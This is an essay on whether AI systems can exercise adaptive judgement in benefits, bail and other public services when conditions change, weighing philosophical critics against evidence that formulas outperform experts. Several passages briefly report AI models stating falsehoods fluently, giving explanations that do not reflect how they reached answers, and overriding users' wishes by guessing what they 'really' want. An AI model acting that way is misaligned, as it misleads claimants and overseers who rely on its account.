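# Can AI Systems Exercise Judgement When Conditions Change?

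## What judgement is, and what changing conditions ask of it

Adaptive judgement is the ability to notice that a rule, model or routine no longer fits the situation, work out why, and still choose a defensible course of action. Courts, benefit offices, hospitals and emergency services have long relied on their staff for it. These services now give some of their work to AI systems, which sort applications, estimate risks, draft decisions and, in some offices, complete the whole transaction. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and officials disagree about whether such systems can exercise adaptive judgement, whether they already do it better than people, and whether people should keep making the decisions either way.

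An invented case from a November 2026 opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, illustrates the disagreement. A caseworker used to read every request in full, but now each one reaches her with an AI recommendation. She can accept it in seconds, but to override it she has to stop, question the reasoning and take responsibility for a different answer. Over time she reads the supporting notes less closely. When someone who missed a deadline because they were in hospital sends a request, the system applies the policy and recommends refusal, and she accepts, as she always does. Researchers call her habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

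### Applying a rule, predicting an outcome, judging a case

Applying a rule means checking the facts against a condition fixed in advance. US benefit claimants have 60 days to appeal, plus five for the post, according to the Social Security Administration's *Good Cause for Extending the Time Limit to File an Appeal* (2023), and a short program can check whether an appeal meets that deadline. Suppose a claimant misses the deadline after a hospital stay. Predicting means estimating something unknown from known cases, such as how likely the appeal is to succeed or what a typical caseworker would do with it. Judging means deciding what ought to happen to this claimant, given the purpose of the deadline and what the hospital stay prevented.

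The newspaper article treats the exception as something only a person can provide, not the policy. Real benefit law can provide for exceptions itself. The US regulation on late appeals, *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (eCFR), excuses a claimant who had "good cause". Its first example is serious illness that kept the claimant from making contact in person, in writing or through a friend or relative, and the list of examples is expressly open-ended. A staff instruction on reviews of representatives' fees, the Social Security Administration's *Late Filed Requests for Administrative Review Under the Fee Petition Process* (1995), contains nearly the same case as the newspaper's. A claimant spent five weeks in hospital, found the notice on returning home and sent in a hospital record, so the official should find good cause. Another example is a claimant who said that a notice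 dated 15 May arrived only on 15 June. That excuse fails because the file records a phone call on 22 May in which the claimant reported having the notice.

So under the American rules the recommendation to refuse would be wrong, because the system that made it had only half the policy. Some cases that seem to call for human mercy can be settled by reading the whole rulebook and the whole file. But the examples in the rules don't cover every case, and someone still has to decide whether a claimant who was home from hospital but too ill to open the post counts as prevented.

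Prediction can produce results surprisingly close to those of judgement. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They modelled each magistrate with a small decision tree, a chain of at most five questions about such things as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the rulings, after the researchers set aside the cases that no good simple model could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the records for a sample of these excluded cases and traced every one to a data error, to charges outside the county that the database lacked, or to a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the structured data did not contain. A hospital stay described in the supporting notes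 is a detail of this last kind. A good fit does not make a ruling right, and a magistrate who thinks hard about each defendant may still rule in a regular pattern.

Adaptive judgement has four steps. The caseworker has to notice that the refusal conflicts with something in the file. She has to diagnose the conflict: a wrong date, an exception that the system left out, or a rule whose makers never thought of such a case. Depending on the diagnosis, she then changes course by correcting the record, accepting the late request, asking for a hospital letter or referring the matter upwards. Finally, she answers for the result by giving reasons to the claimant and to her superiors, and by bearing the consequences if she was wrong. In the article's version, she never gets past the first step. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith includes ethical commitment in the definition of judgement. The four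 steps require less, and an observer can check at least the first three from outside. Whether a machine can answer for anything is part of the dispute.

### Discretion, rules and standards

Judgement is easily confused with discretion, the room a decision-maker has to choose between outcomes that the rules permit. The Council of Europe, in a recommendation to its member states, defined discretionary power as latitude to pick the most appropriate of "several legally admissible decisions". A law review article, *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, offers a handy test: suppose the facts are clear, and ask whether the agency may still make more than one choice. If the law obliged staff to accept a late appeal from anyone whom illness had truly prevented from writing, the caseworker would have no discretion once she had established that fact. She would still need judgement to establish it. (The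 actual regulation is a little looser, since illness is a circumstance in which good cause "may exist".)

The amount of judgement a law requires depends on whether it is written as a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a ban on driving over 60 mph, fixes the outcome in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast, leaves the outcome to be decided in each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) attributes the difference to timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. He argues that rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for people wondering what they may do and for officials deciding what they did. Rules also give bad results in unusual cases. A filing deadline penalises a patient whom nobody meant to punish, and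 a 60 mph limit permits driving at 55 in thick fog.

Open wording is one way to prepare for conditions that nobody can foresee. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how law can help in writing clearer principles for AI systems, notes this benefit but also notes that open wording is harder to interpret and enforce. Accident law, for example, requires a grocery shop to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, without specifying how long. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) point out that circumstances can make once-acceptable conduct unreasonable. A standard can remain in force through such a change, provided that whoever applies it notices the change.

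### Three ways conditions change

Let x stand for the recorded facts of a case and y for the outcome that a system predicts. P(x) is how common each set of facts is in past records, and P(y|x) is how probable the outcome is given those facts. Their product, P(x)P(y|x), describes the whole body of past cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it now handles, and a change in either factor can cause it.

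The first thing that can change is the case mix, P(x). Harris County used to set bail for misdemeanours from a rigid schedule that tied release to the ability to pay. A consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court, ended that in 2019, and magistrates' hearings now deal with fewer but more serious misdemeanours. A hypothetical model built on the old caseload might err in 5% of routine cases and 30% of serious ones. If nine cases in ten were routine, its overall error would be 7.5%. If eight in ten were serious, it would be 25%. The error would rise because the mix of cases had changed, even though the model and the link between facts and outcomes had not.

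The link itself, P(y|x), can also change. The labour ministry of the United Arab Emirates uses a risk-prediction system to identify employers that may need an inspection. In October 2026, Gulf News' *UAE labour market* reported ministry figures of about 212,000 visits in the first half of the year and 15% fewer establishments in violation than a year before. Those figures don't indicate that the link has changed, but a hypothetical case shows how it could. Suppose the system had learned that firms which pay wages late tend to break other rules as well. If employers worked this out, they could pay on time and go on breaking the other rules. A clean payment record would then be weaker evidence of compliance, and inspectors would go elsewhere. The ministry would see fewer violations whether employers were behaving better or had learned to avoid inspection. Inspecting some firms at random would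 help distinguish the two.

People may also change their minds about what a decision is for, and then y is the wrong target. The Harris County decree also made this kind of change. A 2018 model that predicted who would stay in jail under the bail schedule might have been very accurate, but after the decree that accuracy would have been a problem, because the model would have kept picking out people who could not pay. More records from before 2019 could not have fixed this alone, since they show only what the county did, and the new aim came from a settlement about what it ought to do.

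The spill in the grocery shop is a small example of the same point, since how long shops usually take to clean up may differ from how long they should take. Past practice is still relevant. In an earlier survey that Patel and colleagues describe, people placed the "reasonable" amount of something between the average amount and the ideal one. But past practice does not settle how long shops should take. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that predictive accuracy is not itself the goal in public administration, and that rules learned from old data can preserve patterns that no longer match public values.

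These changes are detected in different ways. An office can spot a new case mix by looking at the incoming files. It can detect a changed link only once outcomes arrive, and detection may take longer if the office follows up only the cases its model selects. A changed aim produces no error on the old measure, so someone has to learn of it from outside the data, such as from a statute, a court order, a protest or an argument at work. In principle, an AI system could do this too if it can read documents such as court orders as well as past cases.

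The caseworker could face all of these changes. An epidemic could fill her queue with people just out of hospital. A postal strike could mean that a late appeal was no longer a sign that the claimant had lost interest. Or a legislature could decide that no sick person should lose a benefit because of a deadline, and many of the old refusals in the training data would become examples of what not to do.

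### Which AI, and where the person stands

How the system on her desk could respond to any of this depends on its type. A scoring model learns from past cases to give each new case a number, such as a risk of fraud or of sepsis. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania uses child-welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. A language-model agent is a general AI system that uses a large language model to read, reason and act through tools over many steps. Estonia is moving towards such agents by adding a language model to Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that it can query public databases.

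A scoring model with no field for hospital stays gives the same score with or without the hospital letter. An agent can read the letter, look up the regulation on good cause and request the missing record, but whether it does so dependably needs testing. Some systems that people call AI don't learn. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California run on hand-coded rules, and their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules.

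Much of the public debate fails to distinguish between these, and draws conclusions about AI in general from the failures of scoring models. Rystrøm and colleagues think a risk-scoring model likely caused the Dutch benefits scandal, which prompted much of the academic work. They reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 55% gave too little detail to identify the type of system studied, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence. None had studied an agent. Selecting papers by citations favours older work, so the newest research may be better.

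The inference also fails in the other direction, because an agent that handles an odd case well does not justify the scoring model an office still runs. Language models also have failures of their own. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A model's fluent explanation of an answer also may not reflect how the model reached it.

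The person's role varies too. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision; with a human on the loop, a person supervises and can step in; with the human out of the loop, nobody is involved while the system runs. The Emirati labour ministry reported about 13 million transactions with the human out of the loop between January and 10 December 2025. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driver and a route planner to show how much "human in the loop" can cover. The planner may offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole trip with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

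Abu Dhabi officials favour bringing people in late. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi says governments should use AI to 'rewire' services* (2026), one of them described AI doing everything up to authorisation, with people keeping the final approval. The caseworker is in that position. She is formally free to write a different decision, but she has got into the habit of letting decisions through.

The stakes are higher in critical social infrastructure, meaning services such as courts, benefits, health care and emergency response, whose failure harms many people who cannot go elsewhere. A customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can try another shop, but a claimant whom the benefit office turns away has nowhere else to apply. If one system handles every claim, it will repeat a mistake for every claimant in the same position.

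### Can it, does it do better, and who should

To test whether AI is capable of adaptive judgement at all, an experimenter can change the conditions so that an assumption the system usually relies on is false, keep the goal the same and observe how the system responds. A few clear successes would refute the claim that no machine can exercise adaptive judgement, but they would not show that a benefit office could depend on one of these systems.

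To tell whether AI exercises judgement better than the people who would otherwise decide, we should compare it with real officials handling real caseloads. That standard is lower than one might hope. In Harris County, a magistrate gave similar cases the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, which is close to the rate expected from coin tosses. Such unwanted variation is called noise, though some of the disagreement may reflect differences between cases that the database doesn't record. The comparison should also include a person and a system working together, since the pair may do better or worse than either alone.

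Answering either question does not settle who ought to decide. The article in The National argues for human decision-makers because a resident who gets a refusal wants to know who decided and whom to ask for a second look, and nobody can hold a system responsible. For the most important decisions, it proposes that a named person own the outcome, however good the system becomes. That still leaves open what owning a decision involves, because the caseworker could put her name to the refusal without ever having read about the hospital.

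## The view that machines calculate but do not judge

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, gave this view its most developed form in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished reckoning, the calculating kind of intelligence at which computers excel, from judgement. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of his talk on the same theme, defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. On this view, a system is reckoning whether it refuses a late benefit appeal or reads the appellant's hospital letter and allows the appeal.

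### Reckoning and judgement

Smith's argument takes a whole book, but its core fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging means answering to the world itself, and giving way to it when one's picture of it turns out to be wrong.
2. Nobody can answer to the world in this way unless something is at stake for them, so that the difference between right and wrong matters to them.
3. Nothing is at stake for existing computing systems, or for any that current methods would produce.
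4. So these systems only reckon, however well they do it.

Smith illustrates the first premise with a USB stick, in a passage that Keer (2022) quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the file goes to the wrong one. A person might fall for the trick too, but the computer, Smith says, has no way to tell one particular stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". A benefits system would have the same problem if it could not tell the claimant from whoever the case file describes.

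The second premise comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn". Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that an animal has a stake in reading its surroundings correctly because it may die if it misreads them, while a computer has no such stake. Schrier gives the example of a system that labels a photograph "cat". A person might refuse to apply the label because the cat would then be the main course at dinner, while knowing that the refusal would upset the host. Schrier adds that nobody without a stake in a decision can be accountable for it.

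Smith accepted that an artificial system might one day judge. He was sympathetic to materialism and did not think that judgement needs a soul or a biological brain. He claimed that the methods in use and those on the horizon do not produce judgement, and he thought that more data and computing power would not change this.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the view at a symposium in honour of Brian Cantwell Smith. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions, writing complex code and conversing fluently as reckoning, and holds that AI research has still not begun to deal with judgement. Today's chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no "self" for which anything is at stake. She also makes a more easily checked claim, that AI cannot yet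 deal reliably with the "everything else" that always lies outside the data a system learns from, however much data there is.

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems where a situation needs judgement, and that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning from each other. Mitchell shares both fears. The caseworker who accepts every recommendation in seconds would be an example of both.

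### Skill, choice, wisdom and reasons

Hubert Dreyfus, a leading philosophical critic of AI, based his criticism on how human skill works. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, reconstruct his argument from his writings on chess. Early programs worked by "counting out", which meant going through the possible moves and replies and picking the best. Nobody can count out a whole game, so programmers added rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. Dreyfus held that such rules have exceptions and that part of expertise is knowing when to break them. He thought that a strong player, after thousands of hours of practice, sees this in the position but cannot put it into rules, so he doubted that programmers would ever get it into a machine. Rousse and Scapini describe a similar skill in an experienced nurse, who sees from a patient's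 breathing or colour that the patient is getting worse, often before the monitors show it.

Dreyfus classed chess as a game that was uncomputable in practice, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Critics have mocked him for decades for a stronger claim, that computers would never play good chess, which he never made. Martin and Williams trace the gap in his actual argument to Deep Blue's memory, which held 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of these games came up, the machine checked the grandmaster's move and the game's result, and it favoured moves with a good record. It could therefore use the grandmasters' know-how without anyone having to state it as rules.

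Machine learning does this on a much larger scale. Schuering and Schmid revisit Dreyfus's critique in *What Can Computers Do Now?* and report that progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts. So a machine may be able to learn a skill even if nobody can write it down. The nurse's advantage may also come partly from better information, since a monitor that does not record skin colour cannot respond to it.

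Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, based his case on what computers should be allowed to do. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name, he distinguished deciding, a computation that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgement and involves emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He granted that a computer might develop a sense of itself, but held that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

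Weizenbaum was just as worried about people who calculate when they should choose. A University of St Andrews lecture on his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Although they cared about the outcome, they still treated the decision as a calculation.

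A more recent version of the argument draws on Aristotle's practical wisdom, or phronesis, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. (Smith described judgement as something like phronesis.) In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), Wood and Rebera apply it to systems whose workings neither users nor developers can follow. In their main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, which would make many people ask whether to shoot. They hold that no rulebook can capture this sensitivity to such details. If people could codify it, they argue, someone could and probably would have coded it into the machines already.

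That inference has the same gap as Dreyfus's. These systems are opaque largely because nobody wrote their rules, so the lack of a written rule cannot be what separates the soldier from the machine. They make a narrower and more convincing point that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They also describe human judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. On their account, a commander whose judgement is nearly exhausted may do best to hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system.

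The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes an argument that applies even to machines that make no mistakes. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) imagines two creatures that can predict a human judge's rulings word for word. The Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and the syntax monster does it from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Suppose each takes over as judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only say that, given how the particles were arranged, a human court would have printed this order. The monster can only cite the patterns. Neither answer gives Tom any reason, even a bad one, why he ought to pay. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no such reason. Afrouzi concludes that an AI judge would be like the monster, since it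 too works from correlations.

The argument is convincing about a pure predictor. The small decision trees that reproduced most of the Harris County magistrates' bail rulings are simple versions of the syntax monster, and nobody would accept "the tree predicts detention" as grounds for detaining someone. The argument is less convincing about AI in general. The monster has only patterns because it is defined that way, but whether a language model has only patterns is an empirical question. A Martian could explain a human judge's ruling entirely in terms of particles, and the judge would still have had reasons for it. To apply the argument to a given AI system, someone would have to show that the system has only correlations.

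### Whether a good judge has to care

The phrase "at stake" in Smith's second premise needs care. Courts disqualify a judge who stands to gain or lose from a ruling, and the caseworker loses nothing when she refuses a claimant. Good judgement therefore can't depend on a personal stake in the outcome. It could depend on caring about getting the answer right, which seems to be what Smith meant by a "dispassionate passion". If so, Schrier's suggestion that machines lack a body to suffer the consequences matters less, because human judges seldom suffer the consequences of their rulings either.

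Caring about the right answer makes a caseworker read the supporting notes when nobody is checking. It also lets her notice things she was not looking for, since, as Wood and Rebera point out, something that matters can make people stop even then. But if caring is valuable because of these effects, something else might produce the same behaviour. An agent that reads every page of every file, only because its developers trained it to, would also come across the hospital letter.

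A defender can respond in two ways. They can predict that an indifferent system will eventually stop responding to what matters, most likely in a strange case that its developers did not foresee. This is a serious prediction, and it can be tested. Or they can say that caring is part of what "judgement" means. *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, takes a similar view. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, it argues that judgement relies on imagination, valuation and empathy, and so inherently has a moral side. Anyone may define the word that way, but a benefit office can't use the definition to predict whether its system will find the letter.

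The demanding definition also excludes much of what officials do. Smith called judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which allows that people may often fall short of it. A tired official who follows the usual pattern is not judging in Smith's sense. The argument that people should handle the odd cases therefore requires them to exercise judgement often enough under their working conditions, as well as to be capable of it.

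The premise about answering to the world is hard to test. Suppose a file records that a notice arrived on 15 May, and an agent finds a postal record with a later date, asks for confirmation and corrects the file, replacing a false account with a better one. Smith could object that the agent has only compared one representation with another. But the caseworker, who may never meet the claimant, also works from papers. Smith would answer that she knows the papers are about a person and must give way to the facts about that person. That knowledge shows in what she does when the papers don't match the person, and an agent can do many of the same things. A language model told about the swapped USB stick can work out that the file is now on a stranger's stick and that the owner should get it back. Its behaviour may not show whether it is deferring to the world or to one more description of the world.

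### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the main opposition to the premise that nothing is at stake for a computer. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A belief, for example, is a state that evidence produces and that guides action, whatever it is made of. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies the theory to AI: a system with internal states that play the roles of human beliefs and desires has beliefs and desires. By the same reasoning, a system would have concern for the claimant if it had a state that did everything this concern does in a good caseworker.

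List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a human being consists of about a hundred trillion cells, none of which understands anything. If such parts can make up an agent, a computer's mindless parts don't by themselves show that it isn't one. List's test is whether we can explain a system's behaviour well by treating it as an agent that has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He leaves open whether any current system passes.

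Critics of the idea that AI can judge often point to how a language model produces text. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe this process mathematically in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The model's vocabulary consists of words and word fragments called tokens. The model assigns each token w a probability P(w | c), where c is the text so far, then picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting text is a random walk through a vast network of possible continuations. They conclude that an apparent judgement is only the end of such a walk, and that larger models produce text that is more fluent but no more truthful.

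The description is accurate, but it covers only the output, not how the model arrives at P(w | c). A system that worked out each probability by reading the regulation, checking the file and drawing the right inference would fit the formula equally well. *Against Coercion* makes the general charge that such critics confuse the task developers train a model to do, predicting the next token, with the mechanism the model acquires for doing it.

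Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that predicting a word can also be a logic exercise, as when a model has to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might get the word right from memory, but nothing about the training task stops it from learning to reason. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, consider it a fallacy to move from "it predicts words" to "it just predicts words". A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Cappelen and Dever say that they are not functionalists, so this part of the reply doesn't depend on functionalism being true.

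Defenders of Smith's view have two answers. The more radical one rejects the idea that caring is a component. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) draws on Haugeland and the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that care and the capacity to take responsibility are what make understanding possible. Lemelin opposes "additive" theories, on which a system could presumably process language first and acquire care later. If he is right, someone who takes responsibility for the claimant reads a file in a different way, and assembling functions one by one will never produce that kind of reading. A functionalist will ask what the difference is if every cause and effect is the same. It is hard to see an answer that would persuade someone who didn't already share Lemelin's starting point.

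The more modest answer accepts functionalism but denies that current systems fill the functional role of judgement. A caseworker who learns that she wrongly refused a sick claimant may be troubled for weeks and read the next file differently. A deployed language model typically goes on as before, unless someone retrains it or puts the case into its memory. How much this difference matters depends on how precisely the theory specifies the role, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows for beliefs and desires. A functionalist who looks only at dispositions to think and behave will probably accept that language agents have beliefs and desires. One who takes the role from the scientific psychology of human beings may not, because the agents' internal mechanisms are so different from ours. Functionalism therefore allows that machines could judge, without showing that any present system does. *Anthropomorphism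 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds that performance can support speaking "as if" a system had goals or made inferences, but that any stronger claim must be argued separately for each capacity.

### Which parts of the view performance can test

People who hold this view have predicted that machines would be unable to do certain things, and several of those predictions were wrong. Machines learned to play chess well, and they acquired skills whose rules nobody had written down. In Schrier's account of Smith, no existing algorithm could, even in principle, balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage at a result. Chatbots now routinely point out impossible requests and object to cruel ones. Smith's defenders can say that the outrage is an imitation, and they may be right, but that is a different claim from saying that a machine cannot express it.

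Other predictions have fared better or remain open. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues expect a language model that reads a transcript to take sarcasm for sincerity, or to treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They concede that newer models do better, but cite evidence that these models remain below human level and unreliable across cultures. The comparison is partly unfair, because the human hears the voice and sees the face while the model gets only the words. It would be fairer to compare the model with a person who reads the same transcript.

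Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses Dreyfus and Heidegger to explain this as the structural result of simulating the relations between words without having a world. If that is right, systems of this design should keep hallucinating however much they improve. But hallucination alone is little evidence for this explanation, because people, who do have a world, make similar errors. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often confidently remember "sleep", which was not on it.

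Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a failure that is close to the failure of adaptive judgement. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Language models kept giving this familiar answer even after people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead, which made the answer wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a human lapse. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. The comparison is a fair reason not to conclude from one error that a system cannot reason at all. For a hospital or a court, though, how often such errors happen matters more than whether people make similar ones.

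Mitchell's claim about "everything else" is the most useful of these predictions because it concerns the ability a system needs when conditions change. Researchers can test it by putting systems in new situations, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does with unfamiliar games.

No test result could refute some other parts of the view. Weizenbaum wrote that computer intelligence, however great, would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. That claim does not depend on how well computers perform, and neither does his claim that some choices belong to people. Smith's requirement of commitment is also impossible to refute by testing if it is part of the definition of judgement. Afrouzi presents this as an advantage, since the objection would stand even if AI rulings became indistinguishable from human ones. However, none of these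 claims gives grounds for expecting a machine to get a case wrong. If an AI judge correctly allowed a claimant's late appeal, the claimant would have the right outcome but, on Afrouzi's view, no valid legal decision.

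## The view that AI can judge as well as people, or better

People who hold this view care mainly about whether the claimant gets the right outcome. They compare a system's errors with those of the people it would replace, and they think the human record is worse than most of us assume. This comparison is older than nearly all AI, and for its first few decades it was usually between people and a formula that a clerk could work out by hand.

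### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on two ways of making predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert looks over information about the person, often meets them, and forms an overall impression. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the information. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending on parole and recovery from mental illness. The formulas matched or beat the experts in all of them, with at most one doubtful exception.

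The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later described a typical study of this kind. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of college students. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one test:

predicted grade = a + b × (school grades) + c × (test score)

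Researchers calculate the numbers a, b and c in such a formula from the records of earlier students. This formula was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between experts and formulas from medicine and psychology. They put the results on a common scale and treated small differences as draws. Formulas clearly won 63 of the comparisons, experts clearly won 8, and 65 were draws. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The experts' level of experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when their information included an interview. Nearly half of the comparisons were draws, though people sometimes describe the result as a rout. Still, formulas cost far less than experts, so equal accuracy is a weak reason to prefer experts.

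Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. People are less consistent, as the disagreements between Harris County magistrates suggested. In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also differed in which cases they treated harshly. These two sources of variation contributed equally, each with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 2.4 years. Together they came to about 3.4 years, since 2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4².

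The book also has a formula for what noise costs. If each case has a correct answer, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around it. Suppose, generously, that the judges' average sentence was exactly right. A perfectly consistent machine would still have to be wrong by 3.4 years in every case to do as badly as they did.

That is a low bar, though the formula doesn't account for who bears the errors. Judges err in different directions for different defendants, while a consistent machine's bias affects all of them in the same direction. A language model isn't automatically consistent either, because it picks its words by probability and rewording a file can change its answer. But an office can easily measure this inconsistency by running the same file many times, which is hard to do with a judge who remembers the case.

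### The broken leg

Meehl knew that formulas can leave out rare events that matter. In a 1957 paper, he imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the 750 cases the sociologist used to build and check it.

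The claimant in hospital is almost literally a case of this kind, since a caseworker who reads the hospital letter can see at once that the late appeal doesn't mean the claimant has lost interest. Supporters of formulas may find this argument for keeping a person in the decision harder to dismiss than any other, because their own founder made it.

Meehl meant the exception to be narrow, however. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it almost certainly rules out a trip to the cinema. Most reasons for departing from a formula are much weaker, such as a good impression at interview. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts saw the formula's answer and could overrule it. The experts found too many exceptions and would have done better to keep the formula's answer. Research on judges who override bail scores has found the same for most judges. An office that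 relies on people to catch real exceptions therefore also has to count the false ones.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their quick decisions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's hunch is worth trusting under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes reliably, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet them, however confident they feel.

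Changing conditions undermine human intuition for the same reason they undermine formulas. If employers learn to keep a clean payment record while breaking other rules, an experienced inspector's sense of which firms are dishonest goes out of date along with the risk model. Feedback in public offices is often poor even before conditions change. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claimant may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals, and someone too ill to open the post is unlikely to appeal.

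Machines' failure when the world changes doesn't by itself favour people who also learned their work before the change. People can still stop, read and reason about why the usual pattern might not hold, but this is slow, and the caseworker who accepts recommendations in seconds isn't doing it. However, one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing a person with an algorithm was that changing circumstances were unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

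### Systems that can read the file

The broken-leg case suggests that the formula should handle ordinary cases while a person watches for exceptions. Language-model agents weaken the reason for dividing the work this way because they can read the doctor's report too. In Harris County, for example, an agent with a transcript of the bail hearing would have had the details that magistrates mentioned but the database lacked.

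An agent also has general knowledge, so it doesn't need hundreds of cases involving broken legs to work out that the professor will probably stay at home. Only tests can show whether it uses that knowledge when the injury is one line in a long file and nobody has asked about it.

Reading everything can also make judgements worse. The college formula outperformed the counsellors partly because it did not use the interview or the personal statement, which may have distracted the counsellors more than they helped. An agent that reads the whole file can notice the broken leg, but it may be more easily distracted than the formula by irrelevant details, such as how well a letter is written.

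Two leading developers already rely on their models' judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". According to the Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that only follows instructions literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that nobody fully anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

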